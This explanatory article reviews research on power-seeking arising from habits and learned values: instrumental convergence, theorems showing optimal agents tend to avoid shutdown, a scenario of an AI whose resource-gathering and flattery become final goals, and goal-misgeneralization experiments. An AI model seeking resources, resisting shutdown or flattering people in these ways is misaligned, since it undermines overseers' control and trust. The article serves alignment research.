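# Amortized instrumental strategies: power-seeking through habits and learned heuristics

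## Planning, habit and learned value

An amortized instrumental strategy is a learned way of gathering generally useful things, such as money, allies or control, that an agent follows without working out each time what those things are for. An agent here is anything that acts toward an end, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. For example, a lawyer who found her clients through acquaintances for thirty years may keep collecting acquaintances after she retires. She takes business cards, proposes lunches and remembers the names of people's children, but she couldn't readily say what she would do with another contact. She need not have a hidden plan, since she formed the habit when contacts brought her work and kept it after she stopped needing clients.

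The idea combines two literatures that developed mostly separately. The first covers why capable agents of almost any kind would have reason to seek power, and is largely about artificial intelligence. The second, from psychology and machine learning, covers how people, animals and programs store the results of experience so they don't have to think everything through again.

### Goals, power and instrumental convergence

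A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is worth getting only because it helps to reach something else. At thirty, the lawyer sought acquaintances to get clients, clients to earn income, and income to get whatever she wanted in the end.

Some instrumental goals serve a very wide range of ends. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. Space, time, energy and matter would also help it play chess, as they help with almost any goal.

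In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because achieving them makes many final goals more likely to be met in many situations. Bostrom's list includes survival, better technology and resources. Bostrom adds that an agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or that faces rivals of equal strength, may not gain enough from acquiring more to make it worthwhile.

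Bostrom also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves nearly everyone's purposes. The retired lawyer's case is the opposite, because she still feels the tug after the reason for it has gone.

Power, in this literature, means the ability to achieve many different goals, whether through resources, position, influence or continued operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the notion an exact form for Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. Their measure averages, over many possible goals, how well a perfect decision-maker could do from a given state:

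POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state and represents one possible goal. V\*(s) is the largest total reward obtainable from state s under R, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state, and the fraction in front rescales the total to that of a single reward.

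Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A dead end that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in this way. A policy is an agent's mapping from situations to actions, and their theorems concern optimal policies. Turner and colleagues left the policies that real systems learn to later work, but those are the ones that matter for an agent with little time to think.

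### Direct and amortized optimization

Planning means choosing an act by predicting what would follow from the options and comparing the results at the time of choice. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, sets two conditions for behaviour of this kind: the agent knows what the act leads to, and it wants that outcome at the moment of choosing. In symbols, the agent solves

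a\*(s) = argmax U(s, a)

which reads: in situation s, take the act a that scores highest on the objective U. Machine-learning researchers call this direct optimization. The agent does the whole computation afresh in every situation, like a chess program that searches through possible continuations before each move. The cost climbs quickly. With thirty options at every step, looking four steps ahead means comparing 810,000 sequences.

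Amortized optimization moves the cost to an earlier date. The agent, or whoever trains it, collects many situations together with good solutions to them, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, and then adjusts a function f until its outputs lie as close as possible to those solutions on average:

f = argmin of the average of L(aᵢ, f(sᵢ))

where L measures the gap between the right answer and the answer f gives. From then on the agent only evaluates f(s). If the learning costs C, a planned decision costs p and an evaluation of f costs e, the investment has paid for itself after C / (p − e) decisions, which is why the term comes from accounting. An amortized strategy, more broadly, is any way of acting whose cost fell earlier, in learning or in selection, so that it runs without planning each time. It may be as crude as a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information and works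 well in some settings.

With more computing power for search, a direct optimizer can get closer to the best act under U, including acts that nobody has tried before. Using that power for more training only brings f closer to the pattern in the collected solutions. Under distribution shift, when an agent meets situations that differ from those it learned in, an amortized agent's behavior depends on how f happens to extend that pattern. Whether this makes amortized agents safer than planners is disputed.

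The word "amortized" came by way of statistics. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used "amortized inference" in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can later answer a wide range of questions about probabilities quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked whether people do something similar in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Standard inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Human vision is different, since most people can't make out the dalmatian in a blotchy photograph at first, but once they have seen it, they recognize it at once on every later viewing.

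To test for reuse in reasoning, Gershman and Goodman told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Participants judged whether particular officers would defect, given what others had done. Half of them answered an easier question before a harder one that included it as a step. In that group, participants' answers to the easier question helped to predict their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When the order was reversed, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.11). In a second experiment, participants were also faster when the easier question came first. The correlation is modest and the puzzle was small, so the result is better evidence that reuse occurs than of how much ordinary thought depends on it.

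Most real agents mix the two methods. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) give the example of a driver who follows the usual route home from work almost automatically, but has to consult a mental map when someone asks for toilet paper. Which method people use depends partly on what else they have to think about. In one experiment the paper reviews, people who had to hold two numbers in memory during a choice task relied heavily on stored values and showed virtually no sign of planning. On Kool and colleagues' account, planning is worth the effort when it brings more extra reward than the same effort could have earned elsewhere.

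### Stored acts and stored worth

Past learning can leave an agent with either of two things, and they lead to different behaviour once circumstances change.

A habit is a learned link from a situation to an act, and it operates regardless of the result's current value. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who, deep in thought, walks up to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovation. The familiar path across campus is enough to trigger the familiar approach. When he notices the mistake, he starts to think deliberately and heads for another door.

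Learning can also attach worth to a state or an object because it used to lead to reward, and this worth is called a learned value. In *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, Cushman (2013) gives an example in which every attempt to write a manuscript ends in a trip for ice cream. The wish for ice cream arises automatically because of many past rewards, but the trip takes planning, since Cushman has to find shoes, get out of the door and reach the shop. On this account, the brain has learned that adopting the goal "get ice cream" tends to turn out well, and it then plans how to achieve that goal.

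If the shop moved across town, someone with only a habit of walking there would end up at the old address, whereas someone who had come to value ice cream would look up the new one. The same test separates two versions of the retired lawyer. If the bar association cancels the Thursday reception where she used to meet people, and she has only a habit of attending, she stops collecting contacts or collects them only at occasions that happen to resemble the reception. If she has come to value contacts themselves, she joins a sailing club to meet people. A learned value can thus lead a planner to use all its ingenuity to find new means, where a habit would only repeat the old ones.

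Learned values fall between final and instrumental goals. A planner drops an instrumental goal as soon as it sees that the goal no longer serves any other goal. A learned value doesn't disappear so immediately, and while it lasts it can guide behaviour much as a final goal would, though enough disappointing experience will usually wear it down.

Psychologists disagree about whether habits depend on learned value. On what *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls the value-based view, an organism learns from repeated choices how rewarding each option tends to be, and later acts on those stored values without consulting a model of its surroundings. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of someone who pulls out a phone in every queue. On this view, they do so because the phone has often been enjoyable in queues. The value-free view, which goes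 back to Edward Thorndike's early work on learning, attributes habit to repetition alone.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to equating habit with learning from reward, because such learning always depends on how good the outcomes are, while a true habit is independent of outcomes. Newer accounts also tend toward this value-free view, according to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026). On either view, an agent acting from habit does not check what the result is currently worth. But repetition alone stores no value that a planner could adopt as a goal. If the value-free view is right about most human habits, then a habit of acquiring things and a taste for having them need separate explanations, even if both developed over the same years of practice.

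### A worked example: the tool and the box

Reinforcement learning is training that makes acts more likely when reward has followed them. The learner starts without any list of correct solutions and has to build up estimates from its own experience. A standard rule for doing so, known as Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for the worth of act a in situation s and revises it after every step:

Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

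Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the learner's new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action available there. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate.

Suppose an agent can pick up a tool and use it to open a box. Picking up the tool brings no reward, but opening the box brings a reward of 10 and ends the trial. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. The box is full for the first three trials, and then someone empties it.

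| After trial | Box | Value of taking the tool | Value of opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | full | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | full | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | empty | 6.19 | 4.38 |
| 5 | empty | 5.06 | 2.19 |
| 6 | empty | 3.52 | 1.09 |

Value spreads backwards from a reward to the earlier actions that led to it. On the first trial, the learner picks up the tool before it has learned anything about the box, so the value of taking the tool stays at 0. On the second, opening the box already has a value of 5, so the value of taking the tool rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. By the end of the third trial it has reached 4.5, even though taking the tool has never directly produced a reward.

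A planner that knows the box is empty stops taking the tool at once, but the learner continues, and on the fourth trial the value it assigns to taking the tool rises. When it picks up the tool, it still values opening the box at 8.75, so the update moves the tool's value from 4.5 toward 0.9 × 8.75 = 7.88, to 6.19. The learner then finds the box empty and lowers the value of opening it, but this doesn't affect the tool's value until the next trial. If another activity worth 3 becomes available when the box is emptied, a learner that always picks the highest-valued option takes the tool and finds the box empty four times before it switches. If the alternative is to do nothing, worth 0, it never switches, because the value of taking the tool shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

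A learner does worse if it meets the empty box without starting from the beginning. If it is handed the tool and opens the empty box three times, its stored value for opening falls to 1.09, but its stored value for taking the tool stays at 4.5, because the rule updates only the acts the learner performs. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and programs forecast the future, describes a similar experimental design in which the starting situations never appear while the rewards are changing. A learner of this type therefore keeps preferring whichever start used to be better. Psychologists call such learners model-free because they store values and have no model of what leads to what.

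These numbers show both kinds of storage. At the starting point, ranking acts by Q produces something that behaves like a habit of taking the tool on sight. The learned value of having the tool in hand is max Q(s′, a′), which is 8.75 after three trials. Suppose someone then locks the tool in a cupboard. The ranking does not help, because it covers only reaching for the tool in its old place. A planner that values having the tool at 8.75 will try to find the key to the cupboard, whether or not the box still holds anything. Machine-learning researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

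### Plans that stop at a stored value

A planner would seem to have little use for stored values, given that it can work out the consequences for itself. In practice it can follow them only so far. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people simulate the future for k steps and then fill in the rest from memory, a method they call "plan-until-habit":

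Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_habit(s′, a′)

The r terms are the rewards the agent foresees, and Q_habit is the stored value of acting from the last situation it imagines. When k = 0, the agent relies only on stored values, and as k grows it approaches a full planner.

Suppose the formula is applied to the box just after it has been emptied, following three good trials. An agent that looks two steps ahead sees the tool and then the empty box, so it values taking the tool at 0. An agent that looks only one step ahead values it at 0 + 0.9 × 8.75 = 7.88, which is more than the 4.5 that the model-free learner had stored. This agent may know that the box is empty, but its calculation stops one step too early to use that fact. A learned value can therefore control a plan even when the agent is attentive and its beliefs are correct, if the agent runs out of planning time before it reaches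 the relevant step.

Keramati and colleagues looked for this pattern in two groups of 15 people, who played about 400 rounds of a three-stage game. Each opening choice usually led to a particular second screen, and each choice there usually led to a particular one of four final screens. Only one final screen held a point, which moved after about five rounds. One group had two seconds for each response, and the other had 700 milliseconds.

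The informative rounds were those that a player won by an unusual route. After such a win, a full planner picks the opening that most often leads back to the winning screen. A player who looks one step ahead aims for the second screen that preceded the win, regardless of which final screen followed it, and a player with no foresight repeats the opening choice. The models that best fitted both groups combined full planning with one-step planning and left out pure habit at the opening stage. One-step planning had more weight in the hurried group.

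The evidence that people combine planning with stored values is stronger than the evidence on how much time pressure increases their reliance on those values. The groups were small, and although the one-step pattern was stronger under time pressure after rewarded rounds, a direct comparison found no such difference after unrewarded rounds. At the second stage, when players had only one step left to predict, the estimated weight of habit was 0.37 for those given two seconds and 0.59 for those given 700 milliseconds. Within both groups, players who relied more on stored values at one stage also tended to do so at the other.

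## The argument that an agent can seek power without planning to

Omohundro and Bostrom described agents that reason their way to power. An agent could also come to seek power without such reasoning, if four premises hold:

1. An agent with limited time and computing power has to store solutions, because it can't work out each one afresh.
2. Learning most strengthens the steps that help across many tasks.
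3. Resources and control help across many tasks.
4. Stored tendencies carry over into situations that the agent did not learn in.

Such an agent would tend to acquire resources and control in new situations, whether or not they were useful there, without ever reasoning that power helps.

### How the reasoning drops out

The experiments on reuse and mental effort are strong evidence that limited agents store solutions. It is less obvious why an agent that once pursued money for a reason would keep pursuing it without that reason.

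*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how this could happen to a chatbot trained on long, autonomous tasks. At first the model gathers information, accumulates resources and flatters people because it works out that doing so makes it more helpful. This reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually reduces it until it almost never happens. The model still behaves the same way, but gathering resources has become a final goal.

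An agent does better to seek money without checking whether it would help when the check takes more effort than it saves on average. Suppose checking takes effort c, money is useless in a fraction q of situations, and getting useless money wastes effort w. An agent that never checks wastes qw per situation on average, while one that always checks uses c, so checking is worthwhile only if qw > c. If money is useless in one situation out of fifty and a wasted trip to the bank takes 10 units of effort, the agent should skip any check that takes more than 0.2 units. Agents are therefore most likely to lose track of why they want something when it has nearly always been useful.

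Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a related mechanism they call "the instrumental becomes the terminal". In their example, an AI wants some distant outcome and seeks reward in training only so that it will survive to pursue that outcome later. During training it may never have to do anything except get reward. Its other inclinations, including the long-term ambition, go unused and may fade, leaving an AI that simply wants reward. The mechanism preserves whichever means the agent kept using, which need not be power.

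In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) doubt that a highly capable AI would do without planning. Model-free training adjusts a policy without specifying how the policy computes its actions, so a network trained this way may learn to plan internally. It could then infer that power is useful, and Bostrom's original argument would apply. But a planner that looks only a few steps ahead still relies on stored values, as Keramati and colleagues' experiment suggested, so one agent could seek power through both planning and stored values.

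### What many tasks have in common

An agent might practise ten tasks in rotation, each of which begins with getting money and ends with a different step, such as renting a room or repairing a roof. After 100 successful episodes, training would have reinforced getting money 100 times and each final step 10 times. If every tendency starts with a strength of 0 and each reinforcement closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, then after 20 episodes getting money has a strength of 0.88 and each final step has a strength of 0.19. After 100 episodes, the strengths are above 0.99 and 0.65 respectively.

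Mallen and Shlegeris make the general point using cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its behavior. For example, a pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. The pattern gains influence when reaching for trash earns reward. They compare this with how language models learn general regularities of text in preference to memorizing passages. A widely applicable heuristic receives updates from many more examples than a narrow one.

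The count of 100 depends on the agent treating "get money" as a single act. If it learns ten routines, one for rent money, one for roof money and so on, each gets only ten reinforcements and the lead disappears. Whether an agent learns one routine or several depends on how it represents its situations, which has to be checked case by case. Reinforcement alone also can't distinguish a helpful step from one that merely happened alongside it. An agent that hummed at the start of every episode would have strengthened humming 100 times too, and would need some successful episodes without humming to learn that it made no difference.

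The agent also could not have earned any reward by getting money and stopping there. Mallen and Shlegeris note, for instance, that a drive to gather resources in coding environments would have to combine with other motivations to earn the highest reward. Training on the ten tasks therefore produces both a drive to get money and, for each task, a tendency to spend it.

Kokotajlo accepts that an AI might develop a drive to accumulate resources, but gives a reason to doubt it. Many things correlate with reward in training, and resources and knowledge are a rather specific subset. An AI that learned to use a computer by playing thousands of games might come to want any visible score to go up. A score counter added to its office chat program would then distract it from its work. In those games, raising the score may have correlated with reward as reliably as gathering resources did. Resources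 are more useful than scores outside the games, but that doesn't make training more likely to produce a drive for them.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely such goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3, a fictional AI that automates research engineering in the scenario. They gave 50, 80 and 50 percent for proxies and convergent goals combined, and did not estimate convergent goals separately. Their categories could overlap, and the forecaster who gave 80 percent also gave 90 percent to a catch-all "other" category. The estimates show that all three took learned proxies seriously, but they can't be used to work out a probability for a drive toward power.

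### Whether resources and control really help

Any objection to the usefulness of resources and control counts against both this argument and Bostrom's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than moderate power. They add that a specialized method may often work better than gathering general means first. They reply that an agent can use the specialized method and also gather general means. For example, drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people also look after their health in less important ways.

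That answer applies when an agent has time to spare, but an agent without it can't do everything that would help, so gathering resources has to work better than the direct route often enough for learning to favour it.

What is generally useful also depends on what the agent can already do. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's blog post explaining the power-seeking theorems, gives the example of travelling to a randomly chosen point on Earth. Most people should start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere doesn't need to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise concedes that assuming generic resources help with every end is a considerable idealization.

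### What the theorems add

An example from the blog post illustrates the result by Turner and colleagues about keeping options open. An agent can take candy at once, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. It keeps whichever of the three it ends up with. The rewards for the states are independent random draws. If the agent cares only about the next step, taking candy and waiting are equally likely to be best. If it cares mainly about the distant future, it should head for the final state with the highest reward, and it has to wait to reach two of the three. Waiting is therefore best for two thirds of the possible goals.

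Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption of perfect decisions with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards it receives, can switch its choice from the first set to the second. They illustrate it with a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes:

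| Value of dying | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dying |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dying |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Each assignment that favours dying has two rearrangements that favour survival, so four of the six assignments favour survival. More generally, if every setting that leads to outcome set A has n distinct rearrangements that lead to set B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

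The condition can hold for a training process as well as for a planner. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the designers assign to the game's items. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the first room's key. If its agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general. The condition doesn't require the trained agent to plan, so the agent might consist entirely of habits.

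The result depends, however, on which outcomes the rewards can redirect the agent among. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose that four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If changing the rewards redirects the agent only among first moves, most settings will lead it to a fatal one. If changing them can redirect it among later outcomes, most settings will lead it to survive the first move, because most of those outcomes require it to be alive. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect power-seeking from training that only attaches rewards to immediate acts.

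Training also rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accounted for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. They then placed the agent in a new situation where it could shut down permanently or carry on.

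Their proof starts from a goal that makes shutdown the best choice. It swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some other state that the agent can revisit. The agent can now collect the high reward repeatedly by carrying on, instead of once by shutting down, so it should avoid shutdown. Neither state appeared in training, so the altered goal fits the training just as well as the original. If there are n such revisitable states, avoiding shutdown is the best choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training, which is 90 percent when n is nine.

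Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training, that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that it cares strongly about the future. Their model also has finitely many states and no negative rewards. The result doesn't cover an agent made only of habits, because such an agent has no goal. Their reasoning also depends on the range of goals that training doesn't rule out, whereas the argument about stored tendencies depends on the tendencies that training instills. If an agent values new states because they resemble old ones, its goal is no longer a random draw.

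In a note added to the blog post in May 2023, Turner wrote that its technical claims are correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because the post gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward. In Turner's view, reward shapes what an agent learns, but the trained agent need not be trying to maximize it. Turner considers the work on retargetability more realistic in this respect. This criticism does little harm to the argument about habits, which already treats reward as something that strengthens tendencies. But it weakens Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's defense of that argument, which cites the result about optimal policies as a reason to expect power-seeking from heuristics too.

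Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to relying on the number of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

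Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her is not just lucky not to have the reverse values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more possible arrangements of values that favour crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. The objection is strong, because counting possible goals can't replace an account of how agents acquire their goals. The premise about reinforcement at least offers such an account, although it still has to be tested against actual learners.

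### Whether stored tendencies carry over

Critics of the view that AI is a coherent maximizer suggest that its behaviour may come from many competing heuristics, each active only in certain contexts. A tendency to get money would then operate mainly in situations like those in which it was learned, and tendencies to spend money, finish the job or rest would limit it. Kokotajlo describes a person who pursues political aims among activist friends and commercial aims among colleagues. This person might never think to ask the activists for feedback on an advertising campaign, because the commercial aims are active only among colleagues.

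Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training selects heuristics for their usefulness, so these may well include dangerous forms of power-seeking. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some might be following a learned heuristic that power over others serves their personal ends. This claim about people is a conjecture, and a heuristic that was useful in training may not be applied elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also grant that systems bound by heuristics may be less drawn to extremes than coherent maximizers.

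Varied training may weaken a habit's ties to particular settings. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an AI will often enter a training environment where it knows what would earn reward but has no drive tailored to it. Each time this happens, training strengthens the AI's more general motivations. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow drive for each may be enough. The general motivations they have in mind are also reward-seeking and long-term scheming, so even varied training might produce a reward-seeker or a planner instead of an agent with a broad habit of accumulation.

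Learned values can influence behavior in more situations than habits can, because a planner can find new ways to pursue them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a misplaced value can do even when it is slight. The agent in the paper moves between three states. The ordinary state gives no reward, and the agent takes a long time on average to leave it. It leads to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 for every step the agent spends there. From there the agent can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the ordinary state.

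If the goal is worth 1,000 and the average wait in the ordinary state is 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the agent mistakenly assigns the instrumental state a reward of 50, a twentieth of the goal's. Under that mistaken reward, a full round earns 1,050 in 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 50 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

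The small error does so much harm in this environment because the agent can't reach the goal often but can occupy the instrumental state as long as it likes. Saving for a house is similar, since people rarely buy houses but can go on holding money. Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for their three-state example. They were also concerned with reward functions that AI systems learn from human choices, which tend to mix what people want with what they expect to be useful. An agent could make the same mistake with its own stored values if it came to treat them as rewards in themselves. If it treated them only as estimates of later reward, experience would gradually correct them, as it did with the empty box.

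### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

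Learning offers a shortcut from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. An agent that has found money useful in many tasks may pursue it without first weighing it against everything else it cares about. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder to reach, at least through habit. People who have only ever earned wages have no habit of robbing banks, let alone of seizing a country. An agent acting from habit could reach extreme power only through a long series of familiar steps, while an agent that had learned to value money could plan the robbery. But training can also teach moral restraint, and Thorstad expects broad training to narrow the range of misplaced goals, while accepting that a simple game-playing agent can come to want keys for their own sake.

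### Four questions for the cases

Much of this disagreement is about how real agents learn, and four questions bear on what any particular case can settle.

A habit is more like power-seeking when the thing the agent seeks is useful for many ends. The retired lawyer's contacts could bring her work, advice or a table at a busy restaurant, while the code for her old office photocopier would only let her make copies. If she kept reciting the code, that would show that a habit can outlast its use, but it would have little to do with power.

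An agent may have come to seek power for reasons other than power's past usefulness. The lawyer might have collected acquaintances since childhood because she was sociable, in which case her career did not create the tendency.

Whether we need habit to explain an agent's power-seeking depends on whether the agent looks ahead when it acts. For example, if a woman who often has lunch with useful contacts is quietly planning to run for mayor, her plan is enough to explain the lunches.

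Checking whether power-seeking continues when it is no longer useful, or when the setting is new, can help distinguish a habit from a plan. While a professional is still in practice, a habit of meeting people and a plan to find clients would send her to the same receptions.

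## Keys and chests: an agent that gathered keys it could not use

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a maze game to test whether an agent would keep collecting keys once it had more than it could use. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game and trained a neural network to play it. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests.

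The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, without changing the rules or the reward. For instance, every key would be useful in a training maze with five keys and ten chests, but five of the keys would be useless in a test maze with ten keys and five chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those keys, leaving the remaining chests shut.

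Collecting spare real keys loses the agent fairly little reward. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step of delay. If the last chest is 10 steps away and the detour for spare keys adds 100 steps, the discounted value of opening it falls from 0.99 to 0.90 of the full reward. Chasing the displayed keys can lose the agent the whole reward, because those keys never run out. The three-state agent that Marklund and colleagues described did badly for a similar reason.

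### Why keys

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This works well in the training mazes, where keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. The number of keys the agent finds limits the number of chests it can open, and it will soon come across a chest. Collecting keys is therefore a good proxy, meaning a goal that correlates with the rewarded one during training.

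They suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it is denser than the reward. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest, and early in training it will often find a key and then run out of time. Density can't be the whole explanation, though, because picking up a key never earned a reward. Keys could gain value only through the chests the agent opened afterward, much as the tool gained value from the box in the earlier example.

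Langosco and colleagues also cite Satinder Singh and others, who observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. Those agents received the proxy as their reward, whereas the maze agent learned its proxy even though it was rewarded only for chests.

The origin of the behaviour is unusually clear because the agent was never rewarded for collecting keys. The experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. But keys in this game only open chests, and the agent had no other goal, so the result doesn't show that training favours means that serve many ends.

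### A habit, a learned value or a plan

The paper does not say how often any of this happened. It says that the agent "routinely" put keys first, that its failures were consistent across several training runs, and that average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Lower reward is weak evidence of hoarding, because chests are also harder to find when there are fewer of them.

The paper also does not show what the network was computing. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to run its own search for ways to reach an objective. They formally define goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour, by whether the pursuit of some goal explains an agent's path better than a set of simple fixed responses does. They computed this comparison only for paths they had constructed in a plain grid.

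At least three things could have produced the hoarding. The agent might have had a habit of moving toward anything that looked like a key. It might have valued keys and planned routes to them. Or it might have learned to collect keys first and open chests afterwards, without valuing keys in particular. The agent also chased the displayed keys, which favours the habit explanation, since reaching a picture of a key it already held would not give it another key. But a planner that mistook the picture for another key in the maze would do the same.

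The clearest evidence on how the network stored what it learned comes from CoinRun, the game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but the actor chose its moves without them during play.

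Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an agent guided by them would have stayed there. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

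In CoinRun, the critic had learned to assign value to the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. The same training can therefore give an agent a policy and a value function directed at different things, and we can't infer one from the other. Langosco and colleagues reported this comparison only for CoinRun, so it is unclear whether the critic in the key-collecting agent assigned any value to keys.

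### How much varied training helps

Langosco and colleagues also found a possible remedy in CoinRun. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing the placement in more levels helped further.

The remedy is less dependable than that result suggests. In a related game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide, though an imperfect one, until the region was quite large.

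In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They then mixed some of the key-rich mazes into training, and the failure persisted until these made up about a tenth of the training mazes. The table compares this result with their two cheese games and with CoinRun.

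| Game | What the agent pursued instead | Share of training levels with the two goals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | the dish | about 1% prevented the failure |
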